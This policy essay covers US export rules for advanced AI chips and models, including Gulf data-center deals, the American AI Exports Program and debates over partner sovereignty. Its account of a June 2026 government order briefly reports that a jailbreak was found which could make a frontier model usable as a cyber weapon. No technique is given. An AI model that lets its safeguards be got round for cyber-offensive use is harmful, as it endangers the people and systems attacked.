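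HUMAIN's expansion shows how a project's purpose can change. Saudi officials had described the first chips as a sovereign asset for training national models, but about 60 percent of the new capacity is for an American customer. The expansion isn't drift in Chavez's sense, because it is public, it is larger than the 18,000 GPUs in HUMAIN's first order, and each export to Saudi Arabia needs its own license.

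### The rules Chavez proposes

Chavez wants Washington to use four published criteria to decide who gets advanced chips, large data centers and frontier models. The first is strategic alignment, meaning whether the partnership serves both countries' interests and is likely to last. The second is the intended use, since a hospital system poses less danger than mass surveillance. The third is institutional capacity, meaning whether the country can enforce safeguards, and the fourth is the scale of the deployment.

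Chavez would give close allies with strong courts and good compliance records access by default, provided they met basic conditions such as excluding Chinese hardware and attesting to civilian use. Where a country's legal system can't support credible oversight, he would require direct contractual control, monitoring while the systems run, and limited exposure to frontier capabilities. If that didn't reduce the risks enough, Washington would refuse. The NVIDIA–HUMAIN deal, as announced, seems unlikely to meet this standard, though Chavez doesn't say so.

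Three layers of governance would put the criteria into practice. In one, agreements between governments would set the outer limits, such as how much computing power a country may import and where that computing power may go. Chavez proposes a standard text that each country could adapt, so that diplomats wouldn't have to draft every agreement from scratch.

The Data Center Validated End-User program, which the Commerce Department set up in 2024, would operate below these agreements. It lists trusted data centers outside the United States. A listed operator can receive approved chips under consistent rules, and in return it reports on how it uses them and lets US officials inspect. The program is voluntary, and as of October 2025 no Gulf operator appeared to have joined. Chavez would consider making it compulsory for very large or risky sites while simplifying its requirements. The United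 States could run the program jointly with close allies.

Company contracts like Microsoft's would apply the rules day to day. They can specify who may enter a server room or use a system, which a treaty can't do well. But they work only where an American company is closely involved. The more control the host country has, the more Washington would have to rely on the other two layers.

To carry this out, Chavez asks for more licensing and technical staff at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, specialists at the State Department, and AI officers in key embassies. He again proposes his AI Cooperation Forum, which would also connect the bilateral deals with one another and introduce basic safeguards. He doubts that the Gulf model will transfer easily, because a democracy can't commit billions within months as Abu Dhabi can.

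### Speed and strictness

Chavez repeatedly insists that the system be fast, since Huawei and Alibaba won't wait for American officials. According to a 2024 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, Microsoft complained about how long licenses took even after G42 had reportedly sold its Chinese holdings and removed its Huawei equipment. Emirati sources said Beijing cited the delays as proof that America was arrogant and unreliable.

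Looser terms don't guarantee faster approval, however. Washington approved chips for Microsoft's site in the UAE in September 2024, five months after Microsoft and its partner announced their partnership. Stargate UAE had no comparable contract, and five months after its announcement Washington still hadn't authorized its chips. Stargate is far bigger, so the comparison is rough, but part of the delay in both cases came from negotiating terms that no published rule had settled, and clear criteria would help shorten those negotiations.

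*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to estimate that opening three months late would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center about $178 million, or nearly 2 percent of its lifetime value. A license review need not cause such a delay, because officials could review the license while the data center is being built. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, and a large project in the UAE takes around 22 months from approval to first operation.

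Chavez would start with basic safeguards and add more sophisticated ones over time, but Washington's bargaining position is strongest before it ships the chips. Afterwards it can withhold the next order or revoke the license, and Chavez himself says revoking a license is expensive and politically difficult. Washington would therefore have to set strict terms for a site like HUMAIN's before shipping, even if that slowed the deal.

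The continuing work is also harder to speed up than the initial approval. Inspections, audits and reviews of growing sites all take staff, and Chavez says the agencies already have too few. Without more staff, Washington could probably be fast with allies and strict with a handful of large sites elsewhere, but could not do much more.

### Control, promotion or a coalition

The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 analysis sorts the American debate into three strategies. Supporters of control would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of allies. They worry that a host government could steal model weights or seize a data center, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Supporters of diffusion would sell widely and quickly, because customers rarely switch once they have built on one country's technology. Supporters of leverage would trade access for concessions.

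Much of the disagreement stems from different expectations of how soon AI will transform economies and militaries. If that is only a few years away, even a short American lead is valuable and sharing chips is dangerous, but if it takes decades, market share matters more.

Chavez is closest to the leverage camp but shares the diffusion camp's sense of urgency. The analysis quotes an industry source who feared that country-by-country chip limits would become a "trustometer", showing each government how much Washington trusts it. This is a problem for Chavez too, because Poland could use published criteria to see what it had to fix, but Washington would still be ranking it.

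Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, wants tighter control over what reaches China. He told senators that smugglers had taken the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips there through 2025, or roughly a third of China's computing power. The estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. He also pointed out that Chinese firms can rent chips in foreign data centers without moving them. He supports bills that would require technical measures against chip smuggling and extend export controls to remote access.

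Chavez's partial answer to the rental problem is contracts that require operators to screen their customers, but only one of the four Gulf deals he discusses is known to include such a requirement. Chavez and Feith agree more than their different emphases suggest. Feith wants America to "export confidently to allies and trusted partners". He criticizes the administration for allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Chavez objects to the terms of those sales, under which the US government would take 15 percent of the revenue.

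Feith's figures also weaken Chavez's case for haste. Feith cites estimates that Huawei will make at most the equivalent of 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.9 million for the United States. The preliminary US–UAE agreement alone would reportedly allow up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year. China can't replace an order of that size soon, so Washington has time to insist on good terms with its largest customers. China could more realistically win the business of a country that needs a few thousand chips.

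Janet Egan is more enthusiastic about exports than Feith, but she would limit them. In CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), she recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies while giving other partners plenty of less powerful computing. She would also help those partners get useful applications, so that they have less reason to want their own frontier data centers. Her approach gives officials a clearer test than Chavez's scale criterion, under which they would look harder at a big site but have no rule for when to refuse it. Her limit would have to keep rising, because today's frontier cluster will be ordinary in a few years. It would also be hard to reconcile with a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

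Phillips-Robins and colleagues would shift the effort toward democracies. They accept that the United States should work with the Gulf states but warn against relying on them too heavily, citing their ties to China, their interest in surveillance and the Iranian attacks. They suggest bringing back tiered access to chips, perhaps negotiated with allies this time. That would address much of what Chavez and Eitel disliked about the Diffusion Rule, and it is closer to digital solidarity than any of the Gulf deals are.

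The drawback is that most democracies build slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 42 months to build in Germany, almost twice as long as in the UAE. The war could erase the UAE's advantage. In their prolonged-war scenario, the UAE falls from first to sixth among the ten countries they compare. A coalition would also need allies who are willing to depend on Washington. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allies' doubts about American reliability understandable, but think those countries have no good alternative to American technology.

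## What the United States offers partners, and whether they can rely on it

The Gulf deals took up a great deal of senior officials' time, and Washington can't devote that much time to every country that wants AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, which helps American companies sell ready-made packages of AI technology abroad. The aim is to keep other countries from building on Chinese technology.

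### How the Exports Program works

The order required the Commerce Department to invite proposals from consortia, groups of companies that can together supply the whole AI stack. Each proposal had to name its target countries and explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Applications opened on April 1, 2026, months behind schedule, and closed on June 30.

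The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. An American company must lead each consortium, which must offer hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security and applications. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. Chinese companies can't join, and packages can't include Chinese open-weight models. In exceptional cases, a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" may supply the main hardware or the model, but only in its home country. Mistral could do this in France, for example, as the Berlin think tank GPPi noted in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026).

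In return, American diplomats promote the package, the Commerce Department prioritizes its export license applications, and officials refer it to federal lenders. The rules guarantee neither a license nor a loan. A foreign government could therefore choose a package that US officials promote, and the United States could still refuse to license the chips in it.

The program drew 78 applications. A Commerce official called that three times what the department had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), but GPPi cites former officials who had expected far more. Commerce named the first 33 consortia on November 16, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Salesforce leads one of them, selling AI agents that run on its own cloud software. Commerce was due to open a second track on November 30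 for companies that want support for a single deal and don't offer the full stack. The program is now called the American SI Exports Program because the administration has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents.

### Where the program should sell

Chavez supports the program but thinks it lacks a strategy. In *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, an April 2026 essay for his newsletter Consensus Drift, he pointed out that the rules name no priority countries. Companies choose their own markets and explain why selling there serves the "national interest". The rules use that term for four different decisions but never define it. He expected companies to pick places where they already had customers. The first deal the press linked to the program was a 250-megawatt data center in South Korea, a treaty ally where American companies were already doing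 well.

Chavez wants Commerce to publish a list of markets where government help could change the outcome, based on signs of Chinese influence such as telecom networks and development loans. Huawei, for example, built about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks. He also wants a separate test for each of the four decisions, and public reasons for each choice. The Diffusion Rule angered allies by naming countries, but Chavez thinks this list would be different because being on it would show that Washington wants a country's business.

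The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reached a similar view in its advice to the Commerce Department. IFP calculated that the two main federal lenders have about $305 billion to lend over six years, for projects of every kind. The largest American cloud companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026 alone. Federal money would make little difference in Europe or the Gulf, so IFP would focus it on contested regional hubs such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. It also wants smaller packages for countries with less demand, citing a 1-gigawatt project by Microsoft and G42 in Kenya that has reportedly stalled.

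Winter-Levy and Tawil, who helped write *The Compute Coalition*, likewise want the program to do more than approve deals that companies would make anyway. Their *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) calls for treating it as economic statecraft. Chavez would go further than IFP into markets where Chinese firms are already entrenched, where help matters most but spending is also most likely to fail. Basu's chapter for Carnegie suggests that price will decide many of these contests. According to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), Alibaba and Huawei already sell what they call "AI in a box".

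### The sovereignty gap

Even in the right countries, the program might offer partners the wrong thing. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told Congress that American packages would help countries develop "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology". In *The Sovereignty Gap*, Chavez calls this deployment-layer sovereignty, because the partner controls how a system works locally but still depends on American suppliers. OSTP had not promised uninterrupted access, a right to move to another supplier, or data storage inside the country.

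Chavez argues that many partners want protection from Washington's decisions. When the Commerce Department asked for comments on the program, several companies said it should address customers' worries about control over data, compute, models and deployment. They also raised the risk that the US government would demand a customer's data or cut off the customer's service. A good package can give a customer more control over the technology, but it can't remove the government's powers under American law. Chavez concludes that packages alone can't provide all the protection partners want.

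The companies' comments are indirect evidence, since Chavez infers that they reflect what foreign customers said. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework is more direct evidence, because it ties sovereignty to minimizing dependence on technology from outside the EU, which puts any American package at a disadvantage. Chavez suspects that some rules like this are mainly protectionist. He also accepts that some countries want only local control, and for them there may be no gap between what they want and what the United States offers.

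India is his main example of a country that wants more. Its IndiaAI Mission runs a collection of datasets with access controls, allocates subsidized computing power from several providers, and funds Indian-language models such as BharatGen, so the government can already influence who gets compute and on what terms. American cloud companies also have data centers in India. An export package would add little, and another layer of government approval might slow deals down.

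India is still vulnerable to losing access to American chips, which remain central to its AI systems. Neither the Exports Program nor the IndiaAI Mission protects against that. India's case supports Chavez's claim about packages, but it also shows how little a country can hedge at the chip layer, where Washington has the most power.

The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that an American provider stores abroad, for example in Delhi. If the customer encrypts the data and keeps the keys, the provider may have nothing readable to hand over, but the authorities can still demand it. Chavez thinks the strongest protection is to have a domestically controlled company run the most sensitive systems.

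Chavez sees Pax Silica as a partial answer to partners' fear of being cut off. It is a State Department initiative in which countries with different roles in the AI supply chain coordinate on chips, minerals, energy and investment security. While the Exports Program treats partners as customers, Pax Silica recruits them as producers, so a country that supplies something essential has more influence over the network. Germany and the EU joined in June 2026, according to GPPi. But the declaration contains only a promise to "endeavor to provide access" to the full stack, and many countries have nothing essential to contribute.

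### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 12, four months after Chavez's essay, the Commerce Department did what many partners had feared and ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

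David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's explanation, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

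Commerce didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the department probably used a type of letter that can impose an export license requirement immediately. He finds this plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review raises similar doubts. Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen voluntary reviews of new models and said it was not imposing mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

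Allies had no time to prepare. An article for the Center for European Policy Analysis said the order had angered Europeans and hurt people who used the models to defend against cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly lost access to the models while evaluating them. Chavez thought the Commerce Department's main goal may have been to get the models offline rather than to target foreigners.

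Some American organizations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added new safeguards, and users worldwide regained Fable 5 the next day, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government and Anthropic had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

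### What would have protected a foreign ministry

Suppose a European foreign ministry had been using an American package that day to answer questions from citizens abroad. The service uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, but the data, the application and the servers that run the application are all in the ministry's own country. Late on Friday night, the service stops working and stays down for 19 days.

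Suspension terms might have given the ministry notice, an explanation and time to switch. But they would have had to bind the US government as well as Anthropic, because the company had to obey the order. The government would almost certainly have insisted on a national security exception.

Portability would have helped most quickly. If the ministry had already tested the service with another model, it could have restored the service within hours, though perhaps with worse answers. One of Anthropic's older models would have worked, since the order named only two models. An open-weight model on the ministry's own servers would have been safer, because nobody could have switched it off remotely to comply with another order.

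Holding its own encryption keys would not have kept the service running, because keys protect stored data from a CLOUD Act demand but can't restore access to a disabled model.

A domestic operator would have helped only if it also held the model's weights. Anthropic keeps Fable's weights on its own servers, so a local company reselling access would have lost it too. The ministry could not have had both the best model and protection from a foreign shutdown in the same system. But it could have used Fable every day and kept a weaker model as a backup.

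Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri had recommended some of these protections two months earlier, in CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). They want the program to help pay for confidential computing, which lets a government run AI on sensitive data that even the cloud provider can't read. They also want it to offer American open-weight models and favor bids with local partners.

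They advise letting data cross borders to improve resilience. After the Iranian strikes on AWS's data centers in the UAE, rules requiring data to stay in the country limited the use of backups abroad. Allowing those backups is sensible protection against missiles, but moving from one American data center to another would not have helped the ministry on June 12, and the open-weight models would have been more useful to it.

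### Three theories of AI sovereignty

In *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, written later that June, Chavez described disagreement within the administration over AI sovereignty. Kratsios told countries they could be sovereign by buying the American stack and controlling it locally while their own companies caught up. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty a trap. Commerce offered no theory, but its order showed that access to the best models depended on American decisions.

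According to Chavez, Helberg argues that a country trying to own its compute, data and models will produce small copies of last year's technology. Its sovereign cloud will cost more and do less, he says, and the country will fall a generation behind. He instead proposes "innovation sovereignty", the ability to create something new within a trusted coalition such as Pax Silica.

The small size of most national models and public AI budgets supports this argument, as does the bargaining power the Netherlands gets from its chipmaking equipment. Helberg could even accept that cut-offs will happen, since a ministry that used a much weaker model all year to avoid a 19-day outage might lose more than it gained.

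Chavez agrees that trying to own everything is a mistake, but most governments aren't trying to. They build infrastructure for continuity, legal control, bargaining power and a fallback, even if it never makes a profit. Helberg's advice suits countries that mainly want to compete economically, but it doesn't explain why partners should trust a coalition whose leading member can withdraw the technology. Fable 5 had been offline for 11 days when Helberg gave the speech on June 23.

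Chavez proposes managed interdependence, in which the United States would accept sovereignty as a legitimate aim, work with partners in an open ecosystem, and let them help build the technology. The first two ideas come largely from digital solidarity. He adds assurance, meaning commitments on access and licensing that would survive a change of government.

### Can Washington promise continuity?

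The United States can revoke access whenever it declares an emergency, which seems to undermine any promise of continuity. Chavez replies that "an assurance is not a guarantee". He argues that the United States must be free to stop supplying a country that becomes an adversary or uses American technology against it. He says he doesn't know how allies would react to this condition, but thinks that defining it clearly would build trust.

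His exceptions wouldn't have covered June 12, however, because no ally had become an adversary or misused Fable. The government said the model itself was dangerous, and any administration would want the power to act on such a judgment. But if the promise includes an exception for dangerous models, Washington can use it whenever it judges a model dangerous, as it did in June.

Washington could more credibly promise to follow a procedure in which it limits an order to the dangerous function, reviews it by a fixed date, and restores access to vetted allied institutions at the same time as American ones. Restoring allied access at the same time looks feasible, because the government approved a group of American organizations for Mythos 5 on June 26 and could have included Britain's AI Security Institute. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions. A law would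 be harder to change than a Commerce notice, though it would probably still leave the president emergency powers.

Partners would still have to trust Washington to follow the procedure. They can use weights and chips they already hold without that trust, so portability is the most reliable part of Chavez's proposal.

Exit rights also conflict with Chavez's 2025 CSET brief, in which he counted on high switching costs to keep partners committed, because they would lower those costs. IFP favors leverage more openly, and lists the ability to "revoke access if necessary" as a security advantage of cloud services run by American companies. In *The Sovereignty Gap*, Chavez says the assurances he proposes would reduce American leverage without eliminating it.

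That is plausible if Washington gives up some leverage and keeps the rest. It could promise not to interrupt services that partners already use, except on stated grounds such as diverting chips to China, while remaining free to refuse the next generation of chips or models. Partners would still have a strong reason to cooperate, because AI systems become outdated quickly. But Washington would lose the threat of an immediate shutdown, which is its fastest response when a partner breaks the rules. GPPi expects any US administration to keep using access as a reward and a threat as long as the United States leads in AI.

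Since June, US policy has not given partners more assurance. Commerce announced new chip restrictions on November 16, the same day it named the 33 consortia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and requires licenses for chips going to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The license requirement addresses much of the rental problem that Feith described.

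The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Brazil and Indonesia are two of the countries where IFP most wants the United States to compete. American companies there don't need the new license if they meet reporting requirements, but Brazilian and Indonesian companies need it. The rule therefore makes it harder to set up the domestic operators that Chavez recommends for a government's most sensitive systems.
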